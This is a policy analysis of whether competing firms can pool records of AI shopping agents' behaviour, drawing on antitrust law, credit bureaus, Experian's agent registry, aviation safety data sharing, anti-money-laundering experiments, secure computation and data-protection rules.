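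AI companies have since asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is a much larger request than permission to exchange hashed prompts. Commercial rivalry could also explain their reluctance to share, and even the Just Security article acknowledges that competition and personal feuds may limit cooperation.

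The other reply is that the largest companies could use cooperation to shut out smaller ones. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The newsletter aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may pass it. Its example is Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that searches important systems for security flaws and whose members had exclusive access to a model called Mythos Preview.

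The Forum's own sharing illustrates the difficulty, because the accounts it helps to find belong to companies that compete with its members or are trying to. Anthropic alleges fraud on a large scale, and a company does not need a competitor's permission to close fraudulent accounts. But if a small American startup opens ordinary accounts with three providers to compare their models with its own, and one provider reports it for distillation, all three might close its accounts. The startup would then be unable to make the comparison, and because it is not a member of the Forum, it could not object there. A fair system would give it notice and a way to appeal.

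Former officials who oppose an antitrust exemption generally don't oppose information sharing. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate cooperation on security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, and several suggested business review letters. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

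The legal uncertainty is greatest for joint decisions about which models to release and when. A new private lawsuit mentioned by Legal 500 accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. Sharing the signature of an abusive account carries much less risk, especially if each company decides for itself how to respond. If the agencies extended the 2014 statement to AI and the Forum's members still shared little, antitrust law would be a much less convincing explanation for the lack of sharing.

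### The proposed sharing centre

A government-backed centre could reach companies that the Forum leaves out. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects warnings about cyber threats and passes them to its members. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's national cyber director.

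The plan has made little public progress. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private organisation in Florida has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025), but it is not the federal centre. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing centres. IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, though companies that already belong to a centre may well prefer using it to joining another.

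The government has moved faster on a related project, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI systems discover. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It brings together companies and government agencies to find and fix weaknesses in software. This could help fix flaws that agents exploit, but it would not record what any agent had done. Industry groups say the programme depends on the legal protections of the 2015 Act, so a third lapse could disrupt it.

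### The European rules

European Union law is stricter about some exchanges. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice. It also presumed that companies that stay in the market use what they have learned from each other.

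The main difference from American law is that the European Commission can treat some exchanges as infringements "by object", without proving that they affected the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines put exchanges about planned prices and future capacity in this category. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the category could also include an exchange in which Portuguese banks told each other their planned loan margins and recent lending volumes, even if they had not agreed on what to charge. Sending a message about the hotel group's next contract price would carry a serious risk of infringement, even if the hotel didn't end up paying more. The guidelines also cover information that passes through a third party, so using a neutral holder would not avoid them.

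In Europe as well, sharing old, aggregated or public data usually causes less concern, and a technical signature reveals little about a company's commercial plans. If an exchange restricts competition, the companies can defend it by proving that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that enough competition remains. They normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, without prior approval from the European Commission. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

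Europe has no direct equivalent of the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption. A 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity, known as NIS2, requires member states to let the organisations it covers share information about threats voluntarily. According to its preamble, uncertainty about competition law has discouraged them from doing so, but the directive does not exempt this sharing from Article 101. The Forum's members sell their models in Europe too, so an American exemption would not settle what they may tell each other about customers there.

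## Credit bureaus: why competing lenders stopped sharing, and Experian's registry of agents

For decades, most American lenders have shared their customers' repayment records through credit bureaus, even though they compete for borrowers. The bureaus collect records from many lenders and sell reports on individual people. The three main bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. They don't compete with the lenders that supply their data, so they resemble the neutral party that AgentLair wants to be.

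In the mid-2010s, several of the largest credit card companies stopped reporting how much their customers paid each month. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) measures the change and looks for its cause. The findings are relevant to AI agents because Experian is now building a registry that scores agents.

### What a monthly payment reveals

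No American law requires a lender to report to a bureau, and a lender that reports nothing can still buy data on other lenders' customers. Many lenders report anyway, because borrowers have more reason to repay if other lenders will hear about a missed payment. A lender also benefits when its rivals can see what a customer already owes, since a customer who borrows too much elsewhere may default on every loan. But reporting also shows rivals which customers are worth having. Most payday lenders and "buy now, pay later" companies don't report.

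A lender can learn little from the size of a car loan borrower's monthly payment, because most borrowers pay the fixed instalment. Credit card payments vary much more. About a quarter of customers pay close to the minimum, and a third pay the full statement balance or more.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a card balance of $3,000 on every statement. Anna pays all of it and then spends another $3,000. Ben pays $60, and new purchases and interest add $60. A rival that sees only the balances can't tell them apart. With the payments, it can make two calculations:

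- debt carried over = last month's balance − payment
- new spending = this month's balance − last month's balance + payment

Anna carries over no balance and spends $3,000 a month. Ben carries over $2,940 and adds $60, including interest. Lenders value Anna for interchange, the fee merchants pay on her purchases, and Ben for the interest he pays. A rival could offer Anna a card with travel rewards and Ben one with a lower interest rate.

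Before 2013, bureaus mostly sold a snapshot of the latest month. TransUnion then launched Trended Data, which linked the months together, and Equifax and Experian had similar products by 2015. Lenders could use these products to find high spenders and send them offers, even if the lenders didn't report payments themselves.

### The 53-point fall

Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad used anonymised TransUnion records for a random 10% of Americans with credit reports, covering each month from 2009 to 2022. TransUnion had the right to review the research before release. In November 2013, 89.1% of card accounts in the data included the actual payment. By December 2022 the share had fallen to 35.8%, with most of the drop occurring by the end of 2015.

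Other lenders instead increased their reporting of payments between 2013 and 2022, from 79.4% to 98.4% of car loans and from 84.1% to 99.6% of mortgages. The card companies withheld only payment data and continued to report balances and credit limits.

A few companies account for much of the fall. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, named six large lenders that did not report payments: American Express, JPMorgan Chase, Citibank, Bank of America, Capital One and Discover. They held 69% of card balances in 2021. Two had not reported payments since 2012 or earlier, and the other four stopped in 2014 and 2015. None planned to resume voluntarily, although the CFPB found no material barrier to doing so.

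The study offers three kinds of evidence that the companies were protecting their profitable customers:

- **Payments help to predict who will be profitable.** For card accounts, adding payment histories raised the share of variation in ten-year interchange revenue, after rewards, that a model could predict from 12.9% to 16.9%. For car loans, it barely improved predictions of profit.
- **The lenders that stopped had more to lose.** Their customers spent $1,643 a year more than customers with similar credit scores at lenders that kept reporting, a difference of 31%. Default rates at a given credit score were similar, so risk doesn't explain which lenders stopped.
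- **Customers began to switch.** Trended Data revealed more about people who kept their balances with lenders that reported payments. In late 2013 the most exposed customers were 0.42 percentage points more likely to open a new card in a quarter, compared with a usual rate of 3.22%. The effect disappeared after about two years, as lenders stopped reporting.

The lenders mostly gave the CFPB reasons other than competition. Two noted that reporting was voluntary, and one of them doubted that it was worth the cost. But another company said it began withholding payment data when bureaus started selling products based on that data to buyers that did not have to contribute their own. The estimated effect of Trended Data is also imprecise, because it depends heavily on a few large lenders. Even so, the timing and the contrast with car loans make competition by far the most convincing explanation.

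### Why the large firm withholds

Suppose a large card company has 1,000,000 customers and a small one has 100,000. Sharing full records helps both avoid bad loans, which saves each company $5 per customer a year. It also lets each company identify the other's high spenders, who bring in $400 a year apiece, and win over one in ten of them.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
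| High spenders | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Saved on bad loans | $5.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Lost with poached customers | $8.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Gained by poaching | $0.4 million | $8.0 million |
| Net result | −$2.6 million | +$8.1 million |

Together the companies are $5.5 million better off, but the large one would be better off without the pool.

The large company can do better still by withholding only the payments. If the savings on bad loans come entirely from records of debts and missed payments, it keeps its $5 million and loses no high spenders. It can also keep poaching from the small company, because lenders can buy the data without contributing. Its net gain is then $5.4 million, while the small company's falls to $0.1 million.

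The same incentive could apply to model providers. A full record of agents' activity would show which businesses run the most agents and what they use them for, and the provider with the most valuable customers would have the most to lose by sharing it.

### Neutrality was not enough

Competing lenders stopped sharing payment data even though the bureaus had no lending business to favour and an industry association already coordinated what lenders reported. The bureaus sold other lenders the means to poach a contributor's customers. A contributor therefore needs to know who else can use the pooled data, and for what purpose.

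Britain and Canada also got products like Trended Data, but their lenders continued to report card payments. Under British industry agreements, a lender must contribute data to receive it and can't use it for marketing. Britain also caps interchange fees, which makes high spenders less valuable to lenders. Canada doesn't require lenders to contribute, but it bars them from targeting individuals with card offers. Two countries are limited evidence, but Canada's experience suggests that limits on use can sustain sharing even when companies are allowed to receive data without contributing any.

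One American lender told the CFPB that it might report payments again if access were reciprocal. People in the industry told Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad that the bureaus were unwilling to require this because it would leave them with fewer buyers. A neutral party's commercial interests can thus conflict with its contributors' interests. AgentLair would face a similar choice, since it wants any agent to be able to ask how another has behaved.

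A government can also require companies to share. Some card lenders used to withhold customers' credit limits, which made those customers look closer to their limits and therefore riskier. The Federal Trade Commission made reporting compulsory, and the lenders still withholding limits started to comply in late 2011. In the extreme case, where a customer's entire limit had been hidden, the study estimates that new cards opened with the lenders that had withheld limits fell by 52% in the next quarter, while new cards opened with other lenders rose by 46%. Most customers had a much smaller share of their limit hidden.

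The credit system also gives some reason to think that companies could pool agents' records. Card companies withheld the information that revealed their best customers but continued to report missed payments. Companies might likewise agree to report agents that had been hijacked or had caused losses, even if they refused to share complete histories.

### How Agent Trust works

Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust on 30 April 2026 as a system it was developing with Visa, Cloudflare and Skyfire, a company that builds identity and payment tools for agents. Experian calls the approach "Know Your Agent", after the checks that banks make on new customers. Experian's *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce* describes four steps:

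1. Experian verifies the shopper's identity and payment method and issues a trust token.
2. It links the shopper, their device and their agent, which it calls Human-to-Agent Binding.
3. It checks the shopper's consent, the intended purchase and the agent's behaviour over time.
4. The payment goes through with a payment token, and the agent and shopper receive the decision.

The partners handle other parts of the transaction. Visa provides its Trusted Agent Protocol and payment tokens. Cloudflare can apply the check before the agent's request reaches the shop. Skyfire provides a common format that companies can use to share information about the agent. The shop receives evidence about both the agent and the person it works for, which a signed web request alone does not provide.

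Experian says the check covers the purchase, amount and merchant the shopper authorised. The wrong shoe at $118 would probably still pass, as with AP2's mandates.

### Where the score comes from

The Agent Registry scores each agent on its behaviour and other signs of risk. According to PPC Land's *Fastly gains Experian agent checks*, the scores cover only agents bound to a person, and a score could fall during a purchase if the agent departs from the patterns associated with that person.

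Several companies in the scheme can observe agents directly. Akamai, a delivery network like Cloudflare, joined in May and compares an agent's declared identity with its behaviour (destinationCRM, *Experian Expands Agent Trust Partner Ecosystem with Akamai*). DataDome, which detects automated visitors to websites, had joined by October and claims to assess each agent's session in under two milliseconds (Rijo, 2026, *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*).

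Neither Experian's announcement nor its product page says whether these companies send their observations to the registry, or whether merchants report returns and disputes. Traffic data can show that an agent behaved like a scraper, but probably only the shop or the bank would know that it keeps buying the wrong thing. Agent Trust may become the cross-organisation record that AgentLair says is missing, but a list of partners doesn't show that they pool data.

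The history of Trended Data gives merchants a reason for caution. Experian sells marketing services as well as fraud prevention, and it has advertised its measure of card spending as a way to "target higher spending consumers". Agent Trust links each agent to a verified shopper, so purchase records could show which shoppers spend the most and where. There is no sign that Experian plans to sell these records for marketing, but a merchant would be wise to get a contractual ban on that use before contributing any.

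### A score without an appeal

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* makes the most detailed case against registries like Experian's. Its author also has something to sell, a certification scheme meant to fill the gaps the article identifies. The article objects that an operator can't inspect the scoring model, find out why a score fell or appeal against it. Because delivery networks can apply the check before a request reaches the shop, an operator with a low score might lose access to many shops at once.

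Experian's product page partly addresses this. It says consumers will have "visibility and control" and businesses will have a record they can use in disputes, but it does not describe a way for operators to appeal an agent's low score.

The nearest legal safeguard in the United States is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see their credit files and dispute errors. Related rules require lenders that report to bureaus to do so accurately and not to leave out information if that would be materially misleading. But the act protects consumers, and it is unclear whether it would cover a score that a shop uses to accept or refuse an agent's order. A company whose agent was wrongly given a low score would probably have to rely on its contract with Experian.

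Even if Experian's score is fair, dependence on it could give one company too much control. Experian says Agent Trust works with any platform and adds a signal to a merchant's existing fraud checks, so a merchant could presumably ignore the score or buy another. Nuvei, a payment company, has announced its own registry. Competition would help merchants, but an operator might then need a good score in several registries.

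TheCUBE Research would prefer agents to carry signed credentials that any shop can check without contacting a registry. These work well for proving who runs an agent, but less well for showing how it has behaved, because an operator could show the shop 100 receipts for successful orders and leave out the ten that went wrong. Operators have little reason to present unfavourable records, so someone else has to keep them.

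### New agents and the people behind them

Experian tells merchants they can approve agents with a good record and "challenge or block the ones you can't verify". A new agent could be bound to a verified person on its first day, but it would have no behavioural history. If merchants demanded a high score, it might never be able to earn one. Young borrowers have the same problem, and lenders often start them with a small credit limit.

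Shops could do something similar for agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation before important actions, a receipt and a way to undo mistakes. These measures don't depend on an agent's history. They also work on agents that a registry could not recognise or score, such as one that uses its owner's ordinary browser and never identifies itself, as Comet did on Amazon.

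A low barrier to entry makes scores easier to manipulate. Sharif's proposed payment standard lists "trust farming" and fake identities among its security concerns. An operator might, for instance, make thousands of cheap, honest purchases to build up a score, then use it for fraud. Binding each agent to a real person makes this harder.

It also makes the record more intrusive. Experian describes a continuous history of who the user is and how the agent behaves. If the score depends on whether an agent departs from its user's habits, the system needs a model of those habits. Someone who normally buys office supplies and suddenly orders baby clothes reveals something personal to Experian, even if the agent worked perfectly. Experian says these interactions will be based on consent, but users will have little choice if the main shops refuse unregistered agents.

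### What insurers want from the record

A shop needs to decide whether to accept one order, but an insurer has to estimate the cost of a year's mistakes, so it needs to know how often losses occur and how large they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes both kinds of data as missing.

Insurers may already be paying for agents' mistakes without having priced the risk. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that more than 90% of their exposure may be in policies not designed for agents. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from insurers, AI companies and research organisations including GovAI. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it would benefit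 from some of the report's recommendations.

The report calls for several kinds of information:

- **Incidents.** Insurers would build a shared database from public reports and their customers' private records, using common categories.
- **Usage.** Model providers would help insurers track how much a customer uses AI. Twenty mistakes mean something very different in 1,000 purchases than in a million.
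- **The current system.** Insurers would ask about safeguards and have the agent tested, including by people who try to make it fail.
- **Evidence after a loss.** A customer with a major claim might have to supply a structured report on what went wrong.

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) puts most weight on the agent's authority: what it may do, which systems it can change, and when a person must approve an action. The same model poses a much larger risk when it sends payments than when it drafts letters. Customers' assurances about these controls may be unreliable. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

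A registry score would supply little of this. It might help an insurer tell a suspicious shopping agent from an ordinary one, but it would not show how much past mistakes cost or what controls a company has on its internal agents. American Express will probably learn more about losses from the claims under its own scheme.

Insurers compete too, and one with unusually good loss data might prefer not to share it. Trout and colleagues expect that advantage to fade quickly because agents change so fast. If they are right, an insurer gives up less by sharing its data, though the shared data also goes out of date sooner.

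### An agent can change overnight

A credit history is useful because the borrower remains the same person, but predictions still weaken over time. With payment data, the credit study's model could predict 61% of the variation in a card's interchange revenue net of rewards over one year, but only 17% over ten years.

An agent's history can quickly stop being a useful guide to its behaviour. Suppose a shopping agent has completed 100,000 orders with very few mistakes. Its operator could then switch to a cheaper model that is more easily fooled by planted reviews, instruct the agent to favour shops that pay a commission, or sell the business, as Cursor's maker did, to an owner with different priorities. After any of these changes, Experian's binding could still correctly link the agent to the same shopper, and the agent could keep its old score. A bad record can be just as misleading if the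 operator has since fixed the fault.

*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents, is modeled on credit bureaus and measures a score's "freshness" by its age. It is an IETF Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion, and has not been approved as a standard. Age is a poor test because an hour-old score is out of date if the operator changed the model ten minutes ago. A registry could instead keep a separate history for each combination of model, instructions and tools. But the registry would depend on operators to report every change, and an agent whose instructions changed weekly would never have more than a week of history.

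That may be enough for a popular agent, which could make thousands of purchases a week. But a company's purchasing agent that places ten orders a month would always look new. For such agents, a record of the operator may be more useful than a record of the software, because an operator can keep testing carefully and refunding promptly after it changes models. The company code that Griffin and colleagues propose could link the entries in that record, though the record could also become misleading if the company were sold.

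Agents are also more likely than borrowers to fail at the same time. Two agents that use the same model may fall for the same trick on the same day, whereas one person's missed card payment doesn't usually cause a stranger to miss one. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. An insurer could cover 10,000 agents with excellent individual records and still face thousands of claims from one flaw.

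For these reasons, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests of the current system as a partial substitute for loss history. An insurer could plant a false review on a practice website and see whether the current version of the agent buys the wrong shoe. The insurer would need to repeat the test after each change to the agent, which might still fail in a way nobody had thought to test.

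## Where competitors do pool data: aviation safety and bank payments

Rival American airlines pool flight recordings and staff reports through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry started in 2007. Airlines were agreeing to share more in the same years that the largest American card companies stopped telling credit bureaus how much their customers paid. Banks have done less to pool payment data, but central banks have run two experiments to find out what banks could gain from it.

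### How rival airlines share flight data

Airlines give ASIAS confidential data from aircraft recorders, which log details of every flight. They also give it confidential reports from pilots and other staff, who can report their own mistakes to the airline and the FAA without fear of punishment. ASIAS adds radar tracks, weather records and other public or government data.

Airlines share safety data through the FAA's ASIAS programme, but MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for the agency, holds the data. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and removes crew and company names before sending anything, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). The airline still owns its data, and other participants cannot view it directly. MITRE was chosen partly because it has no commercial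 interest in the data.

Analysts may use data from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme only to find and reduce safety problems that affect the whole system, and nobody may use it to punish. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that a separate agreement between ASIAS and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, barred all parties from using the confidential data to measure one contributor's performance. A board of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies had to approve every study. The board's successor, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, now oversees the programme.

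Even the FAA's own inspectors could not use the confidential data to check on airlines. In the auditors' 2013 survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought seeing national trends would improve their work. The FAA had promised wider access and then postponed it by five years. A follow-up audit in 2021 found that inspectors still could not see national trends. Keeping the airlines' trust therefore means that the people whose job is to find unsafe airlines can't use some of the best evidence.

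In return, an airline gets benchmarks that compare its record with an anonymous industry average. It can learn, for example, that its pilots receive more terrain warnings than other airlines' pilots. Small operators gain the most. *Safety data sharing*, a guide from the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), points out that many of them don't fly enough to measure their own risks. An event that happens once in 50,000 flights may never show up in the records of a company that makes 2,000 flights a year.

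ASIAS says it began with seven airlines, while auditors counted eleven. By 2013 it had 44 airlines, recordings from more than 9 million flights and over 136,000 staff reports. ASIAS says more than 220 operators have now signed up, including owners of business jets and helicopters.

One early study examined terrain warnings in Northern California. These alarms tell pilots they are flying too close to the ground, and crews had reported a growing number that were false or too cautious. Frequent false alarms are dangerous because pilots may learn to ignore the warnings. Analysts used the findings to identify other places in the country with frequent warnings, and the industry adopted three safety measures as a result. A single airline could have found the trouble spots on its own routes but could not have seen a national pattern.

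It is harder to say how many accidents the pool has prevented, because the fatal accident rate for American commercial flights had already fallen by 83% by autumn 2007, when ASIAS was just starting.

### Why pilots report to NASA

NASA runs an older system for reports from individuals, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA wanted pilots to report hazards, but it recognised that they would not trust it with reports of their own mistakes because it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It therefore asked NASA to act as a third party, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The system opened in 1976, now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

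A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can report the mistake to NASA, whose staff remove her name, her airline and anything else that could identify her. The FAA's rules prohibit it from using the report to punish her, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, it will normally waive the penalty if the mistake was accidental and she sent her report within ten days. She therefore benefits from reporting, however the data is later used.

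NASA sends alerts to people who can fix a hazard, and it publishes the anonymous reports in a database that anyone can search. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not check whether the reports are true. The reports can show that a problem exists, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many pilots encountered it and didn't report it.

The argument for a neutral party is about competitors, but in aviation, pilots also feared the regulator. Airlines feared the public, because anyone can request an American agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. On 28 October 2026, the FAA completed an order that exempts from such requests most information the industry volunteers through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. The agency had argued in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) that companies would otherwise be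 reluctant to share. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse. A private holder of AI agents' records could promise confidentiality in a contract, but it would need a law to keep those records out of a lawsuit.

Airlines also give up little to their rivals by sharing safety data. Their fares and timetables are already public, and a recording of a rough landing doesn't show which passengers are profitable. Records of agents' purchases would be much more like the card payment records that lenders withheld.

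### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Plenty of data had already shown the danger. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB, reported that pilots and controllers had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. In one flight-tracking system, 49% of helicopters on the route involved had exceeded the route's altitude limit at least once.

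The measurements did not agree, mainly because each system defined a close encounter differently.

| System | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment | Aeroplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System | Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| The same system | Within 500 feet | 5.6 |
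| Warnings from aircraft collision-avoidance equipment | An instruction to the pilot to climb or descend | 15 |

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. There was no standard definition of a near miss, and the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data. Helicopter operators did not know that their flights had set off collision warnings in airliners, and the army's own safety system listed no near misses in the area.

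The FAA had much of this evidence and an established programme for pooling more, so neither competition nor the lack of a neutral party explains the failure. The failure resembles OpenAI's failure to act on its first alerts in June 2026. Pooled data helps only if someone is responsible for looking for a particular danger and has the authority to act on it.

ASIAS has struggled with inconsistent formats throughout its history. Airlines put similar staff reports into different categories, so MITRE had to translate them into a common set. One airline told the auditors that it captured only 60 to 75% of its flight recordings each month because it lacked the staff to download them. Contributors didn't agree to let analysts match different records of the same flight until 2015, eight years after the programme began. That matching made new studies possible, including one in 2021 on faults in the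 radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway.

### Two experiments with invented payments

A bank looking for money laundering has a similar problem to a shop looking for a misled agent. Suppose a criminal steals $9,000 and moves it through accounts at four banks in two days. The full series of transfers is suspicious, but each bank sees only the transfers into and out of the account it holds, and plenty of honest customers also receive money and pass it on quickly.

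*Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the research arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested whether combining data would expose such chains. The researchers generated artificial payments within and between countries and planted laundering schemes among them. They compared the usual method, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own customers' payments, with methods that analysed the network of payments across banks and borders. The best of these network methods detected up to three times as many complex schemes as the usual method and wrongly flagged up to 80% fewer honest customers.

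To see what those figures could mean, suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to launderers. The banks' own rules catch 300 of the launderers and also flag 1% of honest customers.

| | Each bank alone | Best case in Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers caught | 300 | 900 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 31% |

The fall in false positives would matter as much to an investigator as the extra launderers found, and it would spare nearly 8,000 honest customers from questioning by the banks. But Aurora's combined methods had both more data and better techniques than fixed rules, so a single bank could have got some of the improvement by modernising its own software.

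*Project Hertha* (2025), which the Innovation Hub ran with the Bank of England, gives a more cautious picture. It tested what the operator of a payment system could add to banks' own efforts to find accounts used by criminals. The operator can follow money from bank to bank, much as Visa can follow a card from shop to shop, but it knows little about the customers. The test used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments.

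Working alone, the banks and the payment system each found fewer than half of the criminal accounts. With the payment system's findings, banks found 12% more than they would have alone, and 26% more when the pattern of crime was new to the software. These gains are useful but far smaller than Aurora's. Hertha is probably the better guide for companies that already use good software.

Artificial data lets researchers count the launderers a detector misses, which a bank can't do with real records because it knows only about the launderers it has caught. But the researchers also decide how the simulated launderers behave, so a detector may do well because it has learned patterns in the simulated data. Real criminals would change their behaviour once they knew that banks were sharing data. Neither experiment could show how many real launderers the methods would catch, how much missing or mismatched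 records would impair detection, or whether competing banks would agree to take part.

The studies that argue for pooling data on agents' purchases include no similar experiment. One would be fairly easy to build. A researcher could simulate 500 shops, plant a false review in three of them and measure how much sooner the shops detect it when they pool their data.

### Adding up without handing over

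Companies can sometimes get the benefits of pooling data without giving their records to anyone. Aurora tested several techniques for this, including federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. The easiest technique to understand is a secure sum.

Suppose shops A, B and C have each had one odd order from the same agent, which the customer later returned. One return means nothing to a shop. Three might, but none of the shops wants to tell the others about its returns. They can find the total as follows:

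1. Each shop splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, ignoring everything except the last two digits. Shop A turns its 1 into 47, 82 and 72, which add up to 201.
2. It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other shops.
3. Each shop adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the last two digits of the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announcements together, and the last two digits are the answer.

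| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From shop A, which had 1 odd order | 47 | 82 | 72 |
| From shop B, which had 1 odd order | 15 | 60 | 26 |
| From shop C, which had 1 odd order | 90 | 33 | 78 |
| Announced total (last two digits) | 52 | 75 | 76 |

The announcements add up to 203, so there were three odd orders. Shop A sent shop B the number 82, but that number is random, so shop A could have sent it whether its count was 0, 1 or 50.

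The arithmetic is easy, but the shops first need a shared identifier. They could use the operator's key from a signed web request if they wanted one count for all of that operator's customers. AP2's identifier would not work because it covers only one purchase.

The shops also need a common format, including a definition of an odd order. If shop A counts every return and shop B counts only returns of the wrong product, their total is as hard to interpret as the figures from Washington. They should also add up the agent's ordinary orders, because three mistakes are alarming in 30 orders but not in 30,000.

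Small groups get little privacy. If three shops each report only whether they had an odd order, anyone who sees a total of three knows that all of them did. Two shops that work together can subtract their own counts from the total to learn the third's. A scheme can refuse to publish results from fewer than, say, 20 shops, but that rule would have hidden the pattern in this example.

The calculation also can't detect false entries. A shop with a grudge against the agent's operator could enter 40, and a shop that wanted to hide its planted review could enter 0. The shops could require signed receipts for the orders they count, or limit each entry to a plausible range, but a receipt doesn't prove that the customer received the wrong item.

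The number of messages grows with the number of participants. If 500 shops exchanged numbers directly, every count of one agent would take 249,500 messages. In practice, each shop could send its random numbers to three computers run by different organisations, which would cut the total to 1,500. The result stays private unless all three organisations compare what they hold, so the shops don't need a single party that everyone trusts, but they do have to trust that the three won't conspire. More complicated questions, such as whether several agents follow the same pattern, take far more computing than a sum.

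### What data-protection law allows

European data-protection law applies to a record if it relates to an identifiable person. A shopper's agent buys the shopper's shoes, medicines and presents, so its record is usually a record of the shopper too. If a shop replaces the shopper's name with a code but keeps the list linking the two, the record is still personal data when the shop holds it.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that coded data need not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The organisation that collected the data must still tell those people who the recipients will be. The ruling helps designs like the secure sum, in which the recipients hold only random numbers. The resulting total can still be personal data if it covers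 a payment token that belongs to one shopper and one agent, because it then describes that shopper's orders. A total for a large operator's key describes a company's product.

Companies also need a legal reason to share personal data, and they can't freely reuse it for purposes incompatible with the original one. The General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but companies must still show that the sharing is necessary and weigh it against people's rights. Sharing data to detect planted reviews would probably qualify. Selling a general behaviour score for each agent would be harder to justify, especially if merchants used it for marketing.

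A score can also fall under the rules on automated decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, was itself making such a decision when it produced scores that lenders relied on heavily. If shops turned away shoppers because their agents had low scores, the company that calculated the scores might have to let those shoppers contest them. That could be difficult if several companies calculated the score jointly and none of them held the full record behind it.

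Banks have special legal permission to share some information about customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks that share information about suspected money laundering, as long as they notify the Treasury and follow its rules. From July 2027, a new EU regulation will let banks form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers, after they have assessed the effect on privacy. Neither law covers retailers that want to share information about an AI agent.

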